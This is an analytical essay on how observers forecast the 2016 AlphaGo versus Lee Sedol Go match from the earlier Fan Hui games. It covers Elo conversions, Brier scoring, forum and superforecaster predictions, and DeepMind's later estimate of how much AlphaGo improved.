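# Forecasting an AI-versus-human match from an earlier version's record

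## The forecasting problem and the terms it needs

Before a match between an AI system and a strong human, outsiders have often seen only an earlier version of the system play. The developer has since kept working on it in private, so a forecaster has to judge how a version no outsider has seen will do against a person whose games are well known. A version is a specific combination of the system's program, training, hardware and the interface through which it plays. If the developer changes any of these, the system becomes a different version, even if it keeps the same name.

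An observer in late January 2016 faced this forecasting problem. On 27 January, Silver and Hassabis (2016) announced in *AlphaGo* that AlphaGo, a program from their company, Google DeepMind, had beaten the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 at Go, the ancient Chinese board game of surrounding territory. They had played behind closed doors on 5–9 October 2015. In March, AlphaGo would play five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world.

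The observer had a public record, meaning the results and games of an earlier version, and it was nearly four months old. The observer did not know how strong the October version had been, how much DeepMind had changed it since, how well Lee would play under the conditions of this match, or how chance would affect the five games.

### Elo ratings

Most of this uncertainty can go on one scale. The Elo rating, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess, gives each player a number, and the difference between two numbers predicts what happens when the players meet. A win counts as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. The expected score is the average a player would earn over many games:

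expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

The rating gap is the AI's rating minus the human's, so it is negative when the human is stronger. A gap of 0 gives the AI an expected score of 50%, a gap of 200 gives 76%, and a gap of 400 gives 91%. Each additional 400 points multiplies the AI's odds by ten. In chess, an expected score of 76% may include many draws. AlphaGo and Fan played Go with 7.5 points of compensation for the player who moves second. The half point rules out ties, so the expected score in their match is the chance of winning a game.

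The curve is steepest in the middle, so a rating gain matters more when the two sides are close to level. An AI that starts level with its opponent and gains 200 points raises its chance of winning each game by 26 percentage points. If it starts 200 points ahead, the same gain adds 15 percentage points.

*Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) uses this kind of curve to rate AlphaGo and equates a gap of 230 points with a 79% chance of winning. That figure is right for powers of ten, but the methods section prints the formula with the natural exponential and a constant of 1/400, which would give only 64%. The paper's data also allow a small check on the method. The version of AlphaGo that ran on many machines was rated 250 points above the single-machine version, which implies that it should win 81% of their games. It won 77%,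 with a 95% confidence interval of 70% to 82%.

That check compares two closely related programs. Comparing programs with people is less reliable, because Elo ratings are meaningful only within a pool of players who have met one another, directly or through common opponents. Silver and colleagues rated the programs in an internal tournament at about five seconds a move. They linked that scale to human ratings using only Fan's published rating of 2908 and the ten games he had played against AlphaGo, five formal and five informal, ignoring the difference in time limits. A single rating also leaves out style, so two opponents with the same rating may pose quite different problems to a program, particularly if one of them has found a weakness in it.

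### What the observer did not know

The rating gap between the AI and the human on match day is the old version's rating, plus any change in the AI's rating since then, minus the strength at which the human plays that day.

The old version's 5–0 win over Fan is compatible with a small rating gap. A player with only a 55% chance in each game, which corresponds to a gap of 35 points, will sweep five games about one time in twenty. The sweep also sets no upper limit on the gap, because the gap that best fits five wins and no losses is infinite. Fan won two of the informal games, so including them makes a finite estimate possible. The old version's combined record of eight wins in ten suggests a gap of about 240 points, if one is willing to pool games played under different time limits.

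A forecaster can learn more from the moves than from the score alone. In *Lee Sedol vs AlphaGo*, written before the match, Kierulf, an amateur 3-dan player, drew on professional reviews of the October games and concluded that the version that played them was weaker than Lee. Kierulf also noted that the five games left much untested. A ko, a local fight in which the players capture and recapture in turn, came up only once, and nobody could tell how AlphaGo would handle a long and complicated one. More study of the record makes an estimate of the old version more precise, but only until there are no new situations left to study.

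An earlier version's record can't show how the program changed afterwards. The unknown improvement (a plain description, not an established term) is the change in strength between the version with a public record and the version that plays the match. Hardware alone gives some idea of how large it could be. When Silver and colleagues ran AlphaGo on one machine with a single graphics processor, it rated 2181. With eight graphics processors and the same number of search threads and ordinary processors, it rated 2890, about 700 points higher with no further training. Kierulf listed other things DeepMind could do in five months, including training on more positions, adding a library of openings and changing how the program weighed its two methods of judging a position.

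The unknown improvement can also be negative. A change that fixes one fault may introduce another, and a version that beats its predecessor may still do worse than it against a human who plays differently from both. Training may also fail to fix a fault. Kierulf pointed to a move in the second October game that suited the local position but not the rest of the board, and argued that training the network on the correct move there would hardly change what it had learned from 30 million other positions.

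The developer is much better placed than anyone else to answer this question, because it can run an internal test, a private comparison of the new version with older ones or with other opponents. In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, published on the eve of the match, Brundage observed that Hassabis had access to such data comparing the current AlphaGo with October's. Outsiders did not have access to these data. Organisers can reduce the problem by requiring a frozen version, one that the developer may not change after a set date, and they sometimes give the human a copy to practise against. In January, outsiders could not have relied on any such arrangement between DeepMind and Lee.

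A leading professional's rating is an uncertain guide to their strength against a machine, because it is built on hundreds of games against other humans, without worldwide press attention. Regan (2016) reports in *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* that, by his own analysis, Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, played about 200 rating points below his usual form against IBM's computer Deep Blue. If the two sides had equal ratings, a shortfall of that size would cut the human's expected score from 50% to 24%.

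Fan explained his own defeat similarly in Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat*. He said that humans get tired and want too badly to win, whereas the program was stable, "like a wall". But the conditions may also favour the human, who can adapt between games. In the same article, David Silver, who led the work with Hassabis, said that people have tricks his team could not train against. A forecaster therefore needs a range for the human's strength too, probably one that leans below the published rating.

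Time limits belong among these conditions. Fan lost every formal game, in which each player had an hour plus overtime. He won two of the five informal games, in which each player had only overtime periods of 30 seconds. This is weak evidence that AlphaGo was weaker at fast play, because both of Fan's wins would have fallen among the informal games 22% of the time even if the clock made no difference. Lee's match would allow each player two hours.

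Even when all the ratings are exact, the result of a match still depends partly on chance. A player who wins 60% of single games will still lose a five-game match almost one time in three. A forecaster therefore has to distinguish the match probability, which is the chance of winning the whole contest, from the chance of winning one game. Only a longer match, not better information about either player, would reduce the uncertainty due to chance.

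### A match is not a date

Much of the expert opinion circulating in January 2016 addressed a different question, namely when a machine would beat the best humans at Go. Science News' *Machine trumps man in strategy game Go* reported that Hassabis told a news conference many researchers had expected to wait another five or ten years. Regan had expected human superiority to last until at least 2030. Brundage cites two more accurate forecasts. Michael Bowling, a specialist in computer poker, had allowed five years at most a year earlier, and Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the trend of existing Go programs in 2011 and arrived at four years. Brundage knew of no rigorous survey of experts on the subject, so the familiar claim that "experts" expected a decade rested on a few remarks.

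A forecast of this kind depends on whether anyone will make a serious attempt, how many people and computers they will have, and whether a new method will turn up. Brundage stressed that DeepMind had put 15 to 20 people on the problem and used far more hardware than earlier Go projects, which forecasters could not have predicted from a trend based on small teams. By late January 2016 these questions were settled, because DeepMind had made the attempt, found a method that worked, and arranged an opponent and a date. The forecast now depended on how strong two particular players would be during one week in March.

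The pace of progress affects a match forecast only through the months between the public record and the match. A program that gains 200 rating points a year would gain about 83 in five months, enough to raise its chances in an even contest to 62% a game. Somebody who expects slow progress may still have good reason to back the machine if it was already ahead when last seen, and somebody who expects fast progress may back the human if the machine was far enough behind. Jonathan Schaeffer, the computer scientist whose program solved draughts, told Scientific American that he would bet on the human in March, but that with more work and computing power AlphaGo could quite possibly reach the top "within a year or two", which a win for Lee would not have contradicted.

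A machine's victory in a match shows only that one version beat one person over a few games. Another person might have done better against it, and the same person might do better after a month of practice, so the match does not establish when machines surpass humans.

### Scoring a forecast

A match settles the question on schedule. Platforms such as Good Judgment Open and Metaculus ask their users questions like this, combine the answers into a crowd forecast, and then score that forecast against the result.

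The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with the outcome coded as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose a forecaster gives the AI a 70% chance of winning. If the AI wins, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, and if it loses, the score is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. Lower is better, and a 50% forecast scores 0.25 whatever happens. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added the squared differences for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so scores ran from 0 to 2. Some platforms still do this. Under that version the 70% forecast scores 0.18 or 0.98, so scores from two sites are directly comparable only if both use the same version.

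Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, wanted a score that would give forecasters no reason to misstate their beliefs. The squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 or 0) has this property. If the true chance is q and the forecast is p, the average score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The forecast affects only the second term, which is smallest when p equals q. If the true chance is 70%, a forecast of 70% averages 0.21, while a forecast of 100% averages 0.30.

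A good score can mean little if the forecast came late. In Good Judgment Open's *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016), 571 people took part and the crowd finished at 98% for AlphaGo, which scores almost perfectly. But the question closed on 12 March, after AlphaGo had won the first two games, so the final forecast doesn't show what the crowd thought in February.

A single result also cannot show that a probability was right, and it can prove one wrong only if the forecast was 0% or 100%. In Metaculus' *Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three games remaining?*, 73 forecasters together put the chance at 25%. If the three games were independent and equally hard, that amounts to about 9% for each, or a rating gap of 400 points in AlphaGo's favour. Lee won one of them, so the crowd's Brier score was a poor 0.56. The forecast may still have been right, since events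 with a true chance of 25% happen one time in four.

Lee's win still provides some evidence about the crowd's forecast, though limited. Someone who gave Lee a 50% chance assigned twice as much probability to that result as the crowd did, so an onlooker's trust in that person relative to the crowd should double. If the crowd had given Lee a 1% chance, that relative trust should have grown fiftyfold, since a failure counts for more against a more confident forecast.

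It takes many forecasts to check whether events that a forecaster gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Brier grouped 85 forecasts of rain by their stated probability and compared each group with how often it had rained. The two were related, but not closely enough, and he concluded that the forecaster should adjust his scale. Weather provides a new case every day, but prominent matches between an AI and a leading human are rare and differ in game, format and developer, so even all of them together make a poor sample for this purpose. The main way to judge a forecast of one such match is therefore by how well it used the information that was public at the time.

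## AlphaGo against Lee Sedol: what was known and what was predicted

Before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, outsiders had the moves of five games, the scores of five more, and the ratings in DeepMind's paper. Based on this, people's estimates of AlphaGo's chance of winning the match ranged from 5% to better than even. Hardly anyone thought the October version was as strong as Lee. People disagreed mainly about how much of the gap DeepMind could close in five months.

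### The October record

AlphaGo beat Fan Hui 5–0 in formal games and 3–2 in faster informal ones. To forecast its match against Lee from those scores, people needed ratings for Fan and Lee on the same scale. Many used GoRatings, a website that publishes Elo ratings of professional players. In *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?*, on the Go forum Life in 19x19, seigenblues quoted the site's ratings as 2900 for Fan and 3500 for Lee. In its paper, DeepMind rated the version of AlphaGo that ran on many machines at 3140. That put AlphaGo 360 points behind Lee, which implies an 11% chance of winning each game and about a 1% chance of winning at least three games out of five.

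These ratings were uncertain. Another member of the forum pointed out that GoRatings had only 11 of Fan's games, the latest from December 2014. Kirby noted in the same thread that by early March the site rated Fan at 3053 and Lee at 3533. DeepMind had tied its scale to Fan's rating, so a higher rating for Fan meant a higher one for AlphaGo. If the October version was still 232 points above him, its rating was about 3285, which raised its chance against Lee to 19% in each game and about 5% in the match, without any improvement in the program.

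Professionals who reviewed the five formal games found plenty to criticise. Kierulf concluded from their reviews that AlphaGo sometimes copied standard sequences that did not suit the rest of the board, and perhaps did not properly value *sente*, the initiative a player keeps by making moves the opponent must answer. He also thought Fan had made mistakes that Lee was unlikely to make. Kang Dong-yun, who held the top professional rank, 9-dan, said in the British Go Association's *AlphaGo v Lee Sedol match schedule announced* that AlphaGo played really well but made huge mistakes in standard positions, and that he could not understand how a computer could make them.

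In CNRS News' *Human vs Machine*, published in the week of the match, the specialists Marie-Liesse Cauwet and Olivier Teytaud placed Fan between 600th and 700th in the world. They cited experts who thought that Fan had been ahead for much of the contest and that a stronger player would have won comfortably. They reported that DeepMind's engineers accepted that the October version would have lost to Lee but said the current version was much stronger. Cauwet and Teytaud thought the engineers might be right, since only they could test it.

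The games may still have made AlphaGo look weaker than it was. One forum member passed on a suggestion from Hajin Lee, a professional player and secretary general of the International Go Federation, that AlphaGo might have played only as well as it needed to. DeepMind had trained it to predict who would win, not by how much. Some moves that reviewers marked as mistakes could therefore have lost it points without putting the game at risk.

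People who knew Go well had also misjudged AlphaGo once before. Fan told Scientific American that he had expected to win, and Toby Manning, who refereed the match, had also expected Fan to win. Manning said that when he played through the games afterwards, he could not tell which player was the computer.

### Why most Go players backed Lee

In DeepMind's announcement of 22 February, Lee Sedol said he had heard that AlphaGo was "surprisingly strong and getting stronger", but was confident he could win "at least this time". Youkyung Lee (2016) reported in *Go master* that Lee Sedol was predicting a 5–0 win around that time. Kirby recalled an interview in which Lee Sedol put his chance of winning any one game at about 80%. At 80% per game, the most likely score is 4–1 to Lee Sedol, at 41%, followed by 5–0 at 33%, and AlphaGo wins the match only 6% of the time.

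On 8 March, the day before the first game, Lee heard Hassabis explain how AlphaGo worked. He told reporters afterwards that the program might have acquired human intuition "to some extent" and that he probably would not win every game, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Lee still sure of beating AlphaGo*. He still expected to win the match, but the explanation alone had lowered his confidence, since he had seen no new games.

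Lee Sedol expected an overwhelming victory, but other professionals were more careful. Ke Jie and Lee Chang-ho, both 9-dan, said only that Lee Sedol would win. Kang thought AlphaGo would win some games but lose the match, and he disagreed with people who said Lee was getting a million dollars for nothing. Yoo Chang-hyuk, head coach of the Korean team, said Lee would easily beat the October version but nobody knew how far it had progressed since. Lynn, of the University of British Columbia, overstated their confidence by writing, when AlphaGo was leading 2–0, that the top professionals had expected an overwhelming human victory.

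Hajin Lee gave each side 50%. She told Scientific American that when she first heard of the challenge, she thought DeepMind must have no idea how strong Lee Sedol was. After learning more about AlphaGo, she decided that she was the one who had had no idea. She also knew Lee Sedol personally, so she was better informed than most about both players. DeepMind seems to have given the same figure. A document that Google DeepMind (2016) prepared for the February announcement lists questions it expected from journalists. One of them, addressed to the Korean Go association, mentions that DeepMind expects a 50:50 chance.

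Jonathan Schaeffer preferred to bet on the human. He compared AlphaGo to a child prodigy who had learned very fast but lacked experience, and said that experience had counted for a lot in chess and draughts. He also recalled that Deep Blue had begun to beat grandmasters regularly in 1989 but had needed eight more years to beat Kasparov. The argument from inexperience is hard to apply to AlphaGo, which had trained on millions of positions and on games against itself, although it did lack experience against the best humans.

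Kierulf thought harder than most about what DeepMind could change before March. Besides the upgrades already described, he suggested that it could increase the number of training positions for the network that judges positions from 30 million to 100 million. It could also improve the fast policy that AlphaGo uses to play out imaginary games, and then use the better policy in training that network. More computers and longer time limits would help too, partly because AlphaGo could calculate while Lee was thinking. Kierulf expected a significantly stronger program, but he bet that Lee would lose a game or two and win the match. He didn't estimate how many rating points the changes would add, so another reader could have accepted his whole list and still backed AlphaGo.

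Uberdude (2016) attached a poll to the forum thread they had opened in January. Of the 113 votes in the final count, 80 went to Lee, 23 to AlphaGo and 10 to "too close to call". The most popular score was 4–1 to Lee, with 35 votes. The poll stayed open after the match began. After the last game, Uberdude congratulated seven people on picking the correct score, 4–1 to AlphaGo, but the final count shows 12 votes for it. At least five of these seem to be late, and without them AlphaGo's share falls from 20% to 17%. The vote shares are also not probabilities, because someone who is 55% sure of Lee votes the same way as someone who is 95% sure.

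The discussion under the poll is more useful than the count, because many members said their vote depended on how much AlphaGo had improved, which they didn't know. Hyperpape voted for a 4–1 win by Lee on the evidence so far, but added that five months of training might still close the gap. Seigenblues doubted it, arguing that Go programs had historically made large jumps and then hardly improved for long periods, so there was no reason to expect steady progress from six months of work.

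Kirby was one of two members who estimated how much AlphaGo had improved. He relied on a remark, attributed to professionals, that AlphaGo would be a "scary" opponent for Lee in another two years. He spread the 480 points between Fan and Lee evenly over 24 months, which gave AlphaGo 100 points in five months and a rating of 3150 to 3200, around 200th in the world. But he started from Fan's rating, as if AlphaGo had only matched Fan in October. Starting from 3285 instead gives a rating of 3385, which implies that AlphaGo had a 30% chance of winning each game and about a 16% chance of winning the match. The assumed rate of improvement was the weaker part of the estimate, because it came from the professionals' opinion that AlphaGo needed two more years, which was the point in dispute.

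Another member, pookpooi, extrapolated from AlphaGo's earlier strength. Second-hand accounts put it at about the level of a British amateur 3-dan in February 2015, and pookpooi put it at about 9-dan by October. At that pace it would reach about 13-dan by March and win 5–0, but if its progress was levelling off it might reach 11-dan and win 3–2. Pookpooi offered this only for fun. Somebody else replied that the February and October versions might have run on quite different hardware, in which case the comparison would be weak evidence of how fast the program itself was improving. Even so, the comparison used AlphaGo's own record, and it suggested much faster progress than Kirby had assumed.

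A member called Firebrand asked how long DeepMind had trained AlphaGo before inviting Fan to play. If the program had already learned about as much as it could, it would improve little by March. If DeepMind had hurried, perhaps to publish before Facebook, which was also working on a Go program, the March version could be much stronger. Firebrand declined to guess which was true, not knowing enough about the companies.

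There was one small clue that the version that met Lee might have learned from better players than the October version had. The October version learned from games on KGS, an online server where most of the strong players are amateurs. Uberdude reported in the same thread that the keeper of a collection of professional games had given the collection to DeepMind in December. Nobody outside DeepMind could tell whether the new version had used it or how much that would help.

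### A forecast of 5%

The most detailed case for a low probability came from a Good Judgment Open user called Jean-Pierre. He was a superforecaster, a title the Good Judgment project gives to people with exceptionally good forecasting records. He first gave AlphaGo a 10% chance, then lowered it to 5%. He counted this question among the five he was most confident about, out of about fifty he was forecasting.

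Jean-Pierre started by comparing Fan, a 2-dan professional, with Lee. He thought the gap between them was like the gap between an ordinary International Master, the chess title below grandmaster, and the world champion Magnus Carlsen. He thought Fan would be very lucky to win one game in ten against Lee, yet Fan had won two games against AlphaGo. Jean-Pierre also suspected that Fan had not taken the match seriously and could have won more.

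The first part of this is consistent with the ratings, which implied that Fan had about a 3% chance of winning a game against Lee. But both of Fan's wins came in the fast games, and Lee would be playing at a slower pace. The suspicion about Fan's effort does not fit his account in Scientific American. He said that losing was very hard, and that after the first game he changed his strategy and fought more.

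Jean-Pierre's second argument, about how AlphaGo played, relied on a video review by Myungwan Kim, a 9-dan professional. Kim thought AlphaGo had trouble timing its moves and judging how the value of stones changes during a game. Older Go programs had the same weaknesses, so Jean-Pierre inferred that DeepMind had not solved the main problem. Kim also argued that AlphaGo needed games against 9-dan professionals and that its strength would level off if it mostly played itself.

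Kim could judge the moves far better than most people, but professional players have no special knowledge of how far a neural network can improve by playing itself. The little evidence available was against his claim about training, since AlphaGo had beaten a professional after learning from amateurs' games and from games against itself.

Jean-Pierre looked to chess to judge the speed of progress. By his count, nine years passed between a computer's first win against an International Master and Kasparov's defeat. He allowed that Go programs might make the same leap faster, but called five months "really ambitious". Five months is about 5% of nine years. If nine years were a fair guide, and Go programs were equally likely to overtake humans at any point in that period, the chance of their doing so before the match would be close to his forecast.

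The comparison is useful because it relies on a real case rather than an impression, and Schaeffer had made nearly the same one. But it is a single case, from a different game, with different methods and slower computers. The forecaster also had some evidence about AlphaGo itself. If the reports of its strength in February 2015 were even roughly right, it had gone from amateur level to beating a professional in eight months, a pace nobody would have guessed from the history of chess.

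Jean-Pierre allowed for AlphaGo's unknown improvement since October. He wrote that without it, he would have put AlphaGo's chance of winning the match closer to 1%, which is also what the January ratings imply for the October version. He put the chance of a 5–0 win for Lee at 65% to 75%. If the games were independent and AlphaGo's strength were known, that would give AlphaGo less than a 1% chance of winning the match. His 5% estimate is consistent with that range only if most of the 5% came from the possibility that AlphaGo had improved far more than he expected.

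Another user objected that DeepMind would hardly have chosen such an early date, or offered a million dollars, if it expected to lose. Jean-Pierre did not want to read much into DeepMind's actions. He conceded that he did not know how strong AlphaGo would be in the match and that he "could be making a serious mistake".

### Brundage's extrapolation

Brundage estimated how well the October program would play with more time to think. DeepMind had measured how AlphaGo's rating rose with the number of graphics processors at two seconds a move. Brundage extended this trend to the equivalent of about five minutes a move, which he thought closer to the conditions in Seoul, and got a rating of around 3500. That was Lee's level, reached without any change to the program. Since DeepMind was also working to improve AlphaGo and had hired Fan to help, Brundage gave it "a very good chance" of winning.

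The projection assumes that extra computing adds about as many rating points at high skill levels as at lower ones. Brundage acknowledged that this assumption might be wrong, but defended the method by arguing that a naive model is often better than no model. DeepMind's figures already gave some reason to doubt the assumption. AlphaGo gained 700 points in going from one graphics processor to eight, or more than 230 per doubling. At the top of the range, roughly 60% more hardware raised the rating only from 3140 to 3168, or about 40 points per doubling. Seigenblues had taken the same flattening as a reason to back Lee.

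The projection remains plausible despite the flattening. Five minutes is 150 times as long as two seconds, or a little over seven doublings. If each doubling adds only 40 points, AlphaGo still gains about 300 and reaches roughly 3450. It would fall well short of Lee only if the gains kept shrinking with every doubling, or if extra time helped less than extra processors.

However, the match allowed less than five minutes a move. Each player had two hours, followed by three overtime periods of one minute. If each side makes 90 moves, the two hours average 80 seconds a move. AlphaGo could also think during Lee's turns, so its thinking time per move was between one and two doublings short of five minutes.

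A more serious problem is that AlphaGo already had much more than two seconds a move against Fan. The formal games gave each side an hour plus overtime, and professionals judged AlphaGo's play in those games weaker than Lee's. AlphaGo's rating on the human scale came from its results against Fan, so adding the whole benefit of longer thinking to that rating counts part of the benefit twice.

Brundage also observed that hardware alone had taken AlphaGo from amateur to professional strength, a point that does not depend on the exact figure. This suggested to him that humans occupy a fairly narrow band of the possible range of skill. If so, the gap between Fan and Lee, which seems enormous to Go players, might not be large for a program that was improving quickly. Jean-Pierre had judged that gap by how long it took to close a similar one in chess, which is a large part of why their forecasts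 differed so much.

### The crowds, and a disputed 20%

The two main forecasting platforms both favoured AlphaGo. According to a reader who looked up the histories years later, the crowd forecast on 8 March was 65% on Good Judgment Open and 64% on Metaculus, and both had been fairly stable since early February.

If the games are independent, a 65% chance of winning the match corresponds to about a 58% chance of winning each game, or a rating lead of about 55 points for AlphaGo. Based on the January ratings, AlphaGo would have had to gain about 415 points since October to have that lead. Jean-Pierre's 5% corresponds to a gain of only about 105 points. These conversions treat AlphaGo's improvement as one known number, which neither the crowd nor Jean-Pierre did, but they show roughly how far apart the two were on how much it had improved in those five months.

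The 98% on Good Judgment Open and the 25% on Metaculus, both discussed earlier, date from after play had begun, though they are easy to mistake for forecasts of the match.

A third figure, 90%, comes from the Metaculus question *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human*, which 131 people answered. Any professional's defeat could settle it. The forecast was 30% before the news about Fan, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021). It rose to 90% rather than 100% because people disagreed about whether the match with Fan was official enough to count.

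Some years later, people disputed what forecasters had expected. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, was debating with the AI researcher Paul Christiano about whether AI would improve smoothly, as Christiano expected, or in sudden leaps. Yudkowsky recalled that superforecasters had given AlphaGo a 20% chance against Lee, that he had not disagreed at the time, and that he had changed his mind after the match. If even the best forecasters had thought a win unlikely, AlphaGo was a good example of progress that arrives without warning.

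The reader who had looked up the 65% and 64% figures called the statement false. Yudkowsky replied that both platforms were open to everyone, but he was remembering what superforecasters in particular had said. He linked to a superforecaster's comment on Good Judgment Open as an example. He was surprised that he could have misremembered, since he had bet his own money on the match and advised others to bet on it too.

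At least two superforecasters were below 20% in February 2016. One was Jean-Pierre. The other, in a separate discussion on Good Judgment Open, gave 8% and knew that most forecasts were going the other way. This forecaster had spent perhaps an hour on the question, including reading the news, and admitted that the 8% reflected not only belief but also "playing the game", because the site is technically a competition.

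Two people are also too few to establish what superforecasters thought as a group, and these two were not a random pair. The same user had questioned both of them because their forecasts were so much lower than the 60% or more that others were giving. Yudkowsky's memory may be accurate for the superforecasters he happened to read, but it is wrong about the platforms as a whole. On Metaculus, a fairly large share of users chose 20%, but more than 80% of users went higher. Without the average forecast of all the superforecasters on the question, nobody can tell whether his memory is right about them as a group.

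Somebody else in the discussion suggested that Yudkowsky was remembering the earlier question, about whether a program would beat any professional in 2016. Yudkowsky seems to have meant February 2016, when the news about Fan was already out. But another participant thought the date hardly mattered to Yudkowsky's argument, since forecasters had been surprised by Fan's defeat, if not by Lee's. The jump from 30% to 90% supports the view that Fan's defeat surprised them. They were surprised by how strong AlphaGo had been in October, and they could all take that into account by the time they forecast the match with Lee.

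### The result

AlphaGo won the match 4–1, taking the first three games and the fifth, and all five games ended by resignation, according to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*. Lee won the fourth in 180 moves after AlphaGo had held a strong position, according to Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016).

The table gives the Brier score of each forecast. Lee's figure is the match probability that follows from his 80% for each game.

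| Forecast before the match | AlphaGo's chance | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Jean-Pierre | 5% | 0.90 |
| Lee Sedol (implied) | 6% | 0.88 |
| Second superforecaster | 8% | 0.85 |
| Hajin Lee | 50% | 0.25 |
| Metaculus crowd | 64% | 0.13 |
| Good Judgment Open crowd | 65% | 0.12 |

Jean-Pierre had given AlphaGo a 5% chance of winning. Hajin Lee had given it ten times that probability, and the crowd on Good Judgment Open had given it 13 times, or 65%. AlphaGo's win is strong evidence against the reasoning behind the 5% forecast, but it doesn't show that 65% was right, since a forecast of 90% would fit the result even better.

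Others shared Jean-Pierre's low opinion of the October version, including DeepMind's engineers, according to Cauwet and Teytaud. Jean-Pierre's mistake was to allow too little for AlphaGo's improvement since then. Uberdude made a similar mistake with less confidence. He expected Lee to win 5–0 or 4–1, but with a large uncertainty because he did not know how much AlphaGo had improved. After the last game he wrote that "it turns out to have improved a lot".

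## How much AlphaGo had improved, and what its developer's conduct revealed

DeepMind published its main estimate of AlphaGo's improvement in October 2017, nineteen months after the match. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues rated the version that beat Fan Hui at 3144 and the version that beat Lee Sedol at 3739. The later version had gained 595 points in five months, enough to win about 97% of games against the earlier one. On the January 2016 ratings, the crowd's 65% had required a gain of about 415 points, and Jean-Pierre's 5% had required about 105.

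### What the 595 points measure

The two ratings come mostly from an internal tournament in which DeepMind's programs played each other at five seconds a move. Silver and colleagues also included AlphaGo's results against Fan and Lee, because without them the ratings were "unrealistically high due to self-play bias". The result in Seoul therefore helped to set the March version's rating of 3739. Winning four games out of five suggests a lead of about 240 points over Lee's 3500, or a rating of about 3740. The close agreement may be partly luck, since the tournament games counted too, but the March rating is still not independent evidence that AlphaGo was likely to beat Lee.

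A much higher figure was circulating within two weeks of the match. *알파고 ELO Rating 이 4500??* (세상의모든계산기, 2016), a post on a Korean calculator website, repeated a report that David Silver had said in a lecture at University College London that the March version was rated at up to 4500. DeepMind's *AlphaGo tutorial slides* show both versions on a chart with a scale that runs to 4500. The report is second-hand, and a rating of 4500 is hard to reconcile with Lee's win in the fourth game, because a program 1000 points ahead of him would have less than a 2% chance of losing any game in a five-game match. If DeepMind believed the higher figure, it estimated a gain more than twice as large as the one it later published.

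Go players also measure differences in strength by the number of handicap stones, extra stones the weaker player puts on the board before the game begins, needed to make the game even. Aja Huang, who led AlphaGo's design with Silver, gave a talk in Leiden in June 2016. According to notes that a forum member posted in reply to wineandgolover, in *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed*, he put the March version three to four stones above the October one. In May 2017 Silver put the difference at three stones, as Okun reported from a Go summit in Wuzhen, China.

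Silver added that stones between versions of AlphaGo do not necessarily convert into stones against humans. Professionals at the summit suggested that this is because AlphaGo tends to play slowly when it is ahead. A version that starts with three extra stones may give its opponent many chances to catch up, so the stronger version overcomes a bigger handicap than it could against a careful human. A stone does not correspond to a fixed number of rating points either. Silver also put the next version, AlphaGo Master, three stones above the one that played Lee, but DeepMind's ratings for those two differ by 1119 points rather than 595. One forum member proposed a better measurement, in which a top professional would play AlphaGo and take one more stone after each defeat until the games became even.

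### What DeepMind had changed

Some of the gain came from how DeepMind trained the value network, the part of AlphaGo that estimates who will win from a given position. The October version's value network learned from games that the policy network, the part that proposes moves, played against itself. For the March version, DeepMind used fast games played by the whole program, which searches ahead before it moves. These games were better examples because the winner of a well-played game is more likely to have been ahead in the middle of it. DeepMind repeated the process several times, using each improved AlphaGo to produce games for the next.

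DeepMind also made both networks larger and trained them for longer. The October version had used 176 graphics processors, which DeepMind replaced with 48 tensor processing units, chips that Google designed for neural networks. These ran the networks faster during a game, so AlphaGo could examine more positions in the same time.

Kierulf had anticipated part of this when he suggested that DeepMind could train the value network on games by a better policy. But he could not have known how many points each change added, and Silver and colleagues do not divide the 595 points among the changes. They did measure two later changes to the design of the networks, one of which added more than 600 points and the other about 600. A single design change could therefore add as many points as all of DeepMind's work between October and March.

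### Why DeepMind was uncertain too

DeepMind had private evidence that AlphaGo was much stronger, but no reliable way to tell how strong the new version would be against a human as good as Lee. Chris Maddison, a doctoral student who contributed to AlphaGo, said in the University of Toronto's *Behind the scenes at Google DeepMind Challenge Match* that internal tests had given the team confidence in AlphaGo's chances. The games against Fan served as an "anchor" because they showed how strong AlphaGo had been against a human in October. Maddison said nobody had expected it to improve as much as it did.

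To estimate AlphaGo's chances, DeepMind had to start from ten games against Fan and add the gain it had measured against its own older versions. That gain could easily mislead, because a new version learns largely from its predecessors' games and may get very good at punishing mistakes that they make but a human does not. It may also share their blind spots, which games between versions will rarely expose.

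The ratings of a later program, Leela Zero, show how large the first error can be. In *What is the Elo scale used by Leela Zero?*, a forum member asked about two ratings 882 points apart for the same outside program, ELF v0. Taken literally, the ratings implied that ELF should beat itself 99% of the time. Uberdude replied that Leela Zero's developers calculated its ratings from games between successive versions, which had inflated the scale. Matches against ELF revealed the inflation because ELF had not changed.

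DeepMind knew of at least one weakness in AlphaGo. Hsu (2020), summarising Silver's later account, writes that "holes" in its play appeared in roughly one game in five, and that Silver had predicted before the match that AlphaGo might lose a game this way. If AlphaGo lost those games and won the others, it would have a 94% chance of winning a five-game match and about a two-in-three chance of losing at least one game. But DeepMind could not assume that AlphaGo would win the others, because Lee might be good enough to beat it without finding a hole.

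Lee's win in the fourth game fits Silver's prediction. Maddison said AlphaGo had estimated the chance of Lee playing his decisive move at one in ten thousand. In Leiden, Huang suggested two possible causes for the program's collapse: the right reply lay too deep in the search, or the value network had trained on too few similar positions. By then DeepMind had a version that found the right reply, apparently after more training. A member of the audience asked how many similar weaknesses remained, which is hard to find out from self-play alone.

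### The early date and the million dollars

Outsiders could not see DeepMind's internal tests, so the user who questioned Jean-Pierre on Good Judgment Open tried to infer the results from the company's behaviour. DeepMind had put up a million dollars and chosen to play in March, when it could have waited until April or May and used the extra time to improve AlphaGo. The user was willing to accept 5% as a fair estimate from the October evidence, but thought the announcement should raise it significantly, and asked what reasons there were for staying below 25%.

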